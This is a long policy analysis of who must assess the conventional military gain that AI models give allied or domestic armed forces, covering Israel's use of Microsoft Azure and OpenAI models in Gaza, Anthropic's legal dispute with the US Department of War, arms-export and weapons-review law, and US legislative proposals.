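An army that rents an AI model through a cloud service can lose access at any time, unlike one that has downloaded the model's weights and no longer needs the developer. During the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's military rented storage, translation software and OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Israel is an ally of the United States, where both companies are based, and none of the reported services were related to weapons of mass destruction. The case should therefore show who, if anyone, must assess the conventional uplift that AI models give to an ally.

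### What the army bought

Most of the purchase figures come from two press investigations in early 2025 that drew on internal records. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine carried out one of them with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call. Its article *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that translation made up about half of the AI services the defence ministry bought from Microsoft in an average month of the war's first year. OpenAI's GPT-4 made up about a quarter, and the ministry also bought speech-to-text and document analysis tools. The army had started buying GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before the war, and its use of the model then rose twentyfold.

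The investigations report different growth in the army's total use of AI. +972 reported that use in March 2024 was 64 times the level of the month before the war. The Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that it was nearly 200 times the level of the week before the attack. The different baselines may explain part of the gap. Neither investigation published the starting amount, so the multiples may be large partly because the army had barely used these services before.

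An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that he searched the text for patterns, such as one person giving another directions. He said analysts could then check what they found against the army's targeting systems to work out where someone was. This helps with the "find" and "fix" stages of the kill chain.

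How the army used GPT-4 is much less clear. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which +972 Magazine takes as a sign of combat or intelligence work, but the documents don't show whether GPT-4 ran on any of them. The army may have used it to sift intercepts or to summarise memos. Heidy Khlaaf, whose 2024 paper could cite mostly proposals and sales pitches, called the Associated Press findings the "first confirmation" that armies were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. The evidence supports her claim well for translation and transcription, but only indirectly for GPT-4.

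In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a customised area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the army had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

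### How much the army gained

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the Israeli military's top information technology officer, credited cloud companies with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The military told the Associated Press that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped to reduce civilian casualties. It gave no figures for either claim.

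The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is +972 Magazine's report that Unit 8200 could store the phone calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and those of millions of people with Azure. But the unit had alternatives. One source said buying servers would have been considerably cheaper, and the Israeli government already had a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Microsoft may have contributed most in the first weeks of the ground invasion, when, according to Dembinsky, the army's own systems ran out of capacity and there was no time to build more.

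Nobody has published even that much about the language models. An assessor would need to know how many intercepts the army's Arabic speakers could have read without the models, and how often the models were wrong. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the AP didn't report whose software produced them. If an army translates ten times as many calls and misreads a fair number of them, it will have more targets, but some will be the wrong people.

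### What Microsoft found and what it switched off

After the first of two reviews, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence "to date" that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with software on their own servers, or what Israel's government does on other companies' clouds. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that the company declined to tell the Associated Press how its models helped to sort the intelligence behind air strikes. The review's finding was weak because most of the evidence would have been in places Microsoft had not looked.

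Microsoft opened the second review nine days after the August article and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit. He didn't name the AI services, so it is unclear whether the unit lost access to OpenAI's models.

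Smith also did not say that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms. According to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, the company had told Israeli officials that it had. The services Microsoft had disabled stayed off, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, says only that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of them was consistent with the terms.

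Israel's account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. After the August article appeared, the military told +972 Magazine that it was not working with Microsoft to store or process data, and had not done so before. Microsoft says it sold the defence ministry cloud services and language translation, and that it found records of the storage. The military may have meant only that Microsoft did not take part in handling the recordings, which could be true. Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance. According to +972, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the project at a meeting in 2021. Microsoft says he attended only ten minutes of that meeting.

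The most serious claim, that the recordings helped to plan air strikes, remains unproven. Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the military's files, because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content in such investigations. They worked from invoices, internal documents and emails. A supplier bound by such a promise can tell how much a customer uses its services, but not what the customer gains from them. Anthropic, by contrast, could describe the missile cell's work in Yemen because it could see what the cell had asked Claude to do.

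The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after headquarters examined whether the subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. That month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The summary that followed in June left the factual findings unchanged and did not mention the staff departures.

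### What made Microsoft act

Smith gave much of the credit to the Guardian, whose reporting he wrote relied partly on people outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft had already been under pressure for months. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and 60 investors asked Microsoft in July to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI.

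*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that outside journalism and the legal review, not criticism by staff, triggered Microsoft's actions. It is right about the sequence but understates the role employees played. The journalists had obtained leaked Microsoft documents, and the 11 sources they interviewed included people from Microsoft. Staff seem to have achieved more by talking to reporters than by protesting to their managers.

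Microsoft could act quickly because its standard terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The terms do not limit how much stronger a customer's army may become. If Unit 8200 had stored only the calls of Hamas commanders and found twice as many commanders as a result, its military gain might have been larger, and it would have had a much better case that it was complying with the terms. Microsoft kept selling the ministry other services, including translation. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision an important first step and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

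Disabling the services may not have hindered the army much either. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If it did, the ban forced the unit to migrate its data but did not end the surveillance.

### Whether anyone had to assess the gain beforehand

OpenAI told +972 that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF", but did not answer questions about what it knew of the army's use of its models. It has said little else. Its statement can be true even though the army used its models, because the army bought them from Microsoft, which says that its own terms bind the ministry. When the purchases began in August 2023, OpenAI's policy still prohibited use for "military and warfare". OpenAI removed that clause in January 2024 but still forbade customers to use its products to develop weapons or harm people.

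Neither company's safety framework helped to assess this military use. The army began buying GPT-4 four months before OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 had a section whose heading named both conventional and unconventional weapons, but the tests it described covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattack and highly autonomous AI, so it does not cover uses such as translating intercepted phone calls.

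No export licence for the services seems to be public, and Microsoft probably didn't need one for most of them. Under BIS's older advice, using software in the cloud is not an export. The EAR's rules on military and military-intelligence users do not list Israel. Its rule on rockets and drones does cover Israel, but none of the reported services involved rockets or drones.

The support from Microsoft's engineers is harder to dismiss. Israel's defence ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of it between October 2023 and June 2024, according to +972 Magazine. An intelligence officer said the engineers were so embedded in Unit 8200 that he thought of them as part of it. The engineers knew who their customer was, so if any of them helped to build something on the US munitions list, Microsoft may have needed approval under the ITAR to provide a defence service. Microsoft has not said whether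 it asked for approval.

Israel's defence ministry presumably considered what it would gain before it paid, but it did so for its own purposes and did not have to share its conclusions with anyone outside Israel. The public record shows no requirement for Microsoft, OpenAI or any American official to find out what Israel would gain.

### How governments assess arms sold to a friend

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Microsoft's terms were "like a tank manufacturer" telling a country what it may use its tanks for. Tank makers rarely need to set such limits because their governments set them first. Two sets of rules require governments to assess how a buyer may use the weapons, even when the buyer is a friendly country.

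The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, binds the states that have joined it, and companies only through those states' laws. Under Article 6, a government must refuse an export if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the recipient could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The government must refuse the export if it still finds an "overriding" risk of these harms after considering ways to reduce it. The assessment must be non-discriminatory, so a government can't skip it because the recipient is an ally.

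The United States and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and in 2019 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to ratify it. The treaty therefore does not cover American exports to Israel. The Netherlands and Ireland, where Microsoft stored Israeli military data, are parties to the treaty. They must also follow the EU's 2008 common rules on arms exports, which require each member state to judge licence applications case by case against eight criteria. These include the buyer's respect for humanitarian law, the effect on regional stability, and the risk that the goods will end up with someone else.

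Dutch courts have shown that such rules can constrain a government. In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel from a Dutch warehouse because of a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the decision belonged to the government, but gave ministers six weeks to reassess the licence. Throughout this dispute, Microsoft stored Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, and there was no licence for that storage that a court could examine.

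This is mostly because arms rules work from lists of things:

| What the friendly army receives | Arms Trade Treaty | EU common rules on arms exports |
|---|---|---|
| A missile | The exporting government must assess the transfer | The same |
| Software specially designed for military command and intelligence | Not covered, unless it counts as part of a listed weapon | The exporting government must assess the transfer |
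| A general-purpose model or storage, used through the cloud | Not covered | Not covered |

The treaty lists eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, together with their ammunition and parts. It encourages but does not require states to apply it more widely. The EU's military list is broader and includes software and technology, even when a company sends them electronically. However, it usually covers only software that was specially designed or modified for military use, and GPT-4 was not designed to read intercepts for Unit 8200. A version adapted for a targeting system could be on the list, but an ordinary subscription to GPT-4 is not, even if it gives officers the same help.

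Another European rule comes closer to covering this case. Since 2021, the EU's dual-use regulation has controlled exports of unlisted surveillance technology to any country outside the EU. An exporter must notify its government if it finds through its own due diligence that such an item is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. But the rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance. Ordinary cloud storage would not qualify, though one could argue about a cloud area that Microsoft had customised for a signals intelligence unit.

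Even where the arms rules apply, they do not strictly require officials to measure uplift. A Dutch official reviewing F-35 parts must judge what Israel might do with its aircraft, but need not calculate how many more sorties the parts allow. Still, it is difficult to judge whether a transfer would undermine regional stability without some idea of how much it adds to the buyer's forces. These rules come closer than any other existing rules to requiring an assessment of an ally's conventional gain, but they exclude a general-purpose model because of the kind of product it is, regardless of how much it helps the army.

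### What human-rights due diligence asks of a supplier

In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that courts might order cloud providers to restrict their services to Israel. +972 Magazine reports that the ministry expected similar legislation in the Netherlands. The project went ahead despite the warning, and when Microsoft switched the services off, it cited its own terms rather than any of these laws.

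Those laws draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not binding, but Microsoft says its human rights programme aligns with them. A company following them should identify harm that it might cause or contribute to, or that is directly linked to its products through a customer. It should consult the people who could be affected, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report publicly. If it cannot get a customer to stop causing harm, it should consider ending the relationship. In a war it should also respect humanitarian law and take more care than usual, because the possible harm is greater.

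All this applies whether the customer is an ally or an adversary, which makes it broader than most export controls, and it applies before a contract as well as after a scandal. Microsoft's early dealings with Unit 8200 look poor by that standard. According to +972, the leaked summaries of the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians, who should have been the first people considered in asking whom the project might harm. Microsoft says the meeting was about cybersecurity.

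But due diligence of this kind measures harm to people, while uplift is a gain to an army, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a translation model helps an army find and destroy rocket launchers that are firing on its cities, without hurting any bystanders. The uplift is large, but a human rights assessor might find little to object to. If the same model mistranslates a conversation and the army bombs the wrong house, the army has gained nothing, but the assessor should count the deaths. Recording the calls of millions of people also invades their privacy, even if no analyst learns anything useful from the calls.

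An assessor would nonetheless need some of the same facts for both purposes, such as which unit is buying, what it wants to do and what it can already do. Microsoft now says it is improving the review it carries out before signing national-security contracts. That review is a good time to ask for these facts, because the customer can explain what it wants without Microsoft having to open any files. But Microsoft describes the review's purpose as human rights due diligence, and its summary gives no criteria for turning a customer down. A ministry that expected to become much better at fighting would have no obvious reason to fail the review if it could show that it would respect the law.

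## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

When a developer sells a model to its own country's armed forces, export licences and arms-transfer rules don't apply because the sale crosses no border. Any duty to assess the uplift would have to come from the contract, the developer's own policies or the state's internal checks. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They spent months arguing over which uses of Claude their contract should permit. They hardly disagreed about how useful Claude was to the armed forces, and neither seems to have had to measure it.

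### From the first contracts to the ultimatum

In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir for information classified up to "secret". Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, and in July signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

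Anthropic's terms of use were looser for the military than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used Claude. The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

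The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

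Relations worsened over the raid in which US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir. Scientific American reports that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about it, which alarmed the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

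Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February, in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, but his objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, was mostly about reliability. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department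 to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

Neither exception limited how much Claude could strengthen the armed forces in most of their work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's existing uses of Claude, and wanted them to continue. Anthropic had also entered the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition that winter.

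### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to ban business unrelated to their military work.

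Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer nevertheless ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

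OpenAI had already reached its own agreement. On the night of 27 February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the department would use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* lists three uses that the agreement prohibits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards. Altman has since suggested that the deal was "rushed".

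It is unclear why the department accepted limits from OpenAI that look so much like Anthropic's. One likely reason is that the published excerpt of OpenAI's contract refers to Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy on autonomous weapons. A limit tied to that policy adds little to what the department already required of itself, whereas Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". The cloud condition keeps the model off the drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for any drone with a data link. Anthropic had privately rejected a proposal to keep its models in the cloud.

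### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States attacked Iran within days of the ban, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude to support the strikes. According to Forecast International's summary of the report, Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". These uses cover the first steps of the kill chain and some planning.

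Claude may have done this work inside the Maven Smart System, the software the US military uses to combine surveillance data and identify targets. This is plausible because Palantir builds Maven and had brought Claude onto classified networks. But Forecast International's summary of the Journal's report says only that Claude was used at Central Command, and doesn't mention Maven.

The report also doesn't establish how much Claude contributed. "Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed buildings to bomb, or that it summarised documents for an analyst who was already looking at those buildings. Forecast International similarly points out that Claude could play a minor or a major role in intelligence assessments.

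### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. The courts reached opposite conclusions, partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
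| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | Openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage, and the government was punishing Anthropic's speech | Training Claude to refuse tasks is a form of manipulation, whatever the motive |
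| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government's stated fears didn't fit its behaviour, since officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and discussing how to use its Mythos model. The DC Circuit majority gave more weight to the military's uncertainty. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

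On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision seems to have become public by early December.

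The two sides still describe the disputed terms differently. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would limit conventional uplift much more broadly than the two exceptions. Anthropic's public usage policy does forbid weapons development, but Lin treats it as undisputed that the company had agreed to drop most restrictions for the department.

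### Who had to measure the gain

Anthropic doesn't seem to have had any duty to assess what Claude added to US forces' capabilities. Its safety framework didn't cover conventional uplift, and California's law excludes lawful federal activity. Neither side has mentioned a contract term that required such an assessment. Anthropic would also have struggled to carry one out, because it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov gives them.

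The department was in a much better position to test the model, and it did so. Before each new version of Claude enters operational use, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and model baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations.

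The comparison with people is the closest thing in the case to a measurement of uplift, but it compares the model with a person rather than comparing a unit that has the model with one that doesn't. The department could have compared units too, but the court record describes tests for approving a model, not an estimate of military strength.

US law requires some measurement of military value for the largest weapons programmes. They must pass realistic operational tests before full production, and testers have to judge whether the weapon would be effective in combat. Such programmes are usually far larger than a $200 million agreement, and a subscription to a general-purpose model doesn't look like a weapons programme.

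No assessment of the uplift seems to be public. Hegseth's phrase "exquisite capabilities" and Amodei's reference to the "substantial value" of Claude to the armed forces are praise, which both men had reasons to give. The removal order gave the department an unusual chance to measure the uplift by comparing how many reports an intelligence unit processed, and how many mistakes it made, before and after losing Claude. If the unit switched straight to an OpenAI model, however, the comparison would show only the difference between the two companies' products.

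### Directive 3000.09

The department also has two checks of its own before it uses new weapons. Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its strictest procedure applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Michael's post), and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The developers must then test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review the weapon again before it enters service, and lawyers examine it at both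 stages.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

A general-purpose model that drafts target lists would not trigger the senior review, because it isn't a weapon and an officer chooses from the list. Even the software inside a weapon may find, track and rank possible targets without a senior review if an operator decides which ones to attack. The review would apply if the military connected the model to a weapon that attacked targets on the list without a person choosing them first.

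In practice the difference may be small. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, told Scientific American that a military can automate most of the targeting while a human still approves each list. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target has little opportunity to exercise judgment, but the directive sets no minimum time. Amodei's exception covers only fully autonomous weapons, so it also would not have stopped Claude from drafting target lists.

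### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law provides the other check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still conducts similar reviews under a Pentagon policy that dates from 1974.

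The American review starts when the department intends to acquire or modify a weapon or weapon system. Military lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans it, whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could aim it at a military target. If the weapon passes, commanders must still obey the law of war in each attack.

Claude would probably not have triggered this review when the department bought it, since it was a general-purpose product for analysis and planning. Article 36 is broader because it covers any new "means or method of warfare". A state that starts choosing its targets with a language model has arguably adopted a new method, even if it uses the same bombs as before. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, calls for thorough Article 36 reviews adapted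 to AI-enabled systems. It also notes that decision-support systems, which advise people instead of firing, have attracted much less international debate than autonomous weapons.

If lawyers did review such a system, they would need to know how often it confuses civilians with soldiers. Vals' test, in which an Anthropic model usually marked an Iranian school as a military target, produced that kind of figure. The lawyers would also have to decide whether each new version needs another review, because Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model and must replace it with a newly trained one.

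Neither check measures how much stronger a system makes the armed forces. A system that tripled the number of lawful strikes a day would pass a legal review without anyone having to calculate the increase, and the state could keep the review's results secret.

### Whether an elected government answers for its own forces

One could reply that nothing is missing here, since voters choose the president, Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, and courts can hear complaints. The purpose of defence procurement is to make those forces more effective. MeriTalk reports that, after an early ruling against Anthropic in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.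 Amodei himself accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

This is a strong argument about who should decide, and a good reason not to give a developer a veto over operations (Anthropic denies having sought one). But it doesn't show that anyone has measured the gain, and elected representatives can't weigh the gain without a measurement. Congress could demand the department's test results, in secret if necessary. Until it does, the claim that the government answers for its AI-assisted forces depends on an oversight power that legislators may not have used.

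Accountability to American voters also does little to protect people in other countries. If Claude helps Central Command find targets faster, Iranians bear the consequences, and they cannot vote in US elections. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance does not protect them either. Dorsey and colleagues note that it covers only Americans, and add that other states may see the dispute as a sign that major powers want as much freedom of action as possible. However, every effective weapon affects foreigners who have no vote, and states do not generally owe their rivals an estimate of their strength. The effects on foreigners are a better argument for strict legal reviews than for making the developer measure uplift.

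The argument from accountability is weakest when the government might use its new ability against its own voters. Amodei's example is that US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A model can combine those records for a whole population. A government with that ability could watch the opponents, journalists and officials who are supposed to hold it to account.

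A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, since the government can go to a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One of them, OpenAI, did hesitate at least briefly. Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote on 3 March that the company would not yet deploy its models to the NSA or other defence intelligence agencies, to leave time to deal with surveillance loopholes "through the democratic process". That process would work better if legislators knew how many people's records one analyst could combine with and without a model.

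A final reply is that the developer knows things about its model that no one else does. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. The department can test a model's answers, but it didn't train the model and may not know where to look for faults. During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She meant this as a reason to defer to the department's distrust of Anthropic, but it is also a reason to want the developer's help in testing.

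A good assessment requires both sides to share what they know, and the designation makes that less likely. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. A developer that finds that its model chooses targets unreliably now has a commercial reason not to disclose this.

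## Proposals to give someone the duty

Neither Anthropic nor the Defense Department seems to have had a duty to assess conventional military uplift. Congress could create one. It had passed no such law by early December 2026, but several proposals would require outside tests of leading models or set out how to run them.

Two of the proposals are bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, or pay at least $1 million a day. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in July 2026. It would make large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and licensed outside organisations would check the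 very largest developers. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would have CAISI test the most capable models before release. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponisation and tests to go with it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and written by Carter Musheno, an intern there, gives advice on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

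| Proposal | Who would assess | Standard | Recipients that count | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Likelihood of "weaponization" (undefined) and other incidents | US adversaries and terrorist groups | The developer; Congress gets an analysis of trends | Recommended mitigations |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Any, except lawful federal activity | Commerce Department; frameworks are public | Corrective action; emergency order for an imminent risk |
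| OpenAI | CAISI | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, self-improvement | Not specified | The public, through the developer | Recommended mitigations; the developer decides |
| Gupta and Reddie | CAISI | Performance on military, cyber and CBRN tasks | Any | The public gets aggregate results | New export-control thresholds |
| CSIS | CAISI, other departments and outside experts | What an actor can do with and without the model | Novices, experts, organisations and states | Enough disclosure for auditors | Safeguards for the weakened barrier; no obligation |

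### Which weapons and which armies count

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a legal duty to assess conventional uplift. Its tests would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including "weaponization by a foreign adversary", a foreign terrorist organisation or another US adversary. The bill doesn't define weaponization or limit it to CBRN weapons, so on an ordinary reading the term includes drone guidance software. Foreign adversaries are those on a Commerce Department list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The clause would also cover the Houthis, whether or not they count as a state, because the State Department designated them a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025.

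However, the likelihood of weaponization is a poor measure of uplift, because some adversary will almost certainly try to use a strong model for weapons work. It would be more useful to estimate how much that adversary would gain, but the bill doesn't require this.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN clause. Adding conventional weapons too would not cover the drone software, because the deaths must come from a single incident. The definition is in the bill itself, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rule-making power as narrow, so the commerce official who would write the detailed rules could not easily fix this. The bill's verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a stronger allied army could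 count as both a benefit and a risk.

The ATOMIC Act, a bill described in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, would require developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give the Energy Department access to test for nuclear risks. A bill on weapon guidance could use the same structure. Lists of national security risks mostly omit conventional weapons, though *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the abbreviation CBRNE, where the E stands for explosives.

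Gupta and Reddie's definition is much broader. A system is weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a "decisive asymmetric advantage" in a conflict, or to help substantially with either. A system that nobody has used this way also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things. The definition applies regardless of the user's nationality or the computing used in training. Guidance code would count because it helps to cause physical harm, and jamming software could count if it gave a decisive advantage, even if it injured nobody. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, too small for any threshold based on computing to cover.

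A definition this broad could cover ordinary engineering. Gupta and Reddie exclude systems that would need substantial retraining to become dangerous, such as a model for monitoring crops. That exempts specialised models, but a general-purpose model needs no retraining to switch from tracking cyclists to tracking tanks. Almost every strong coding model would therefore count as weaponised.

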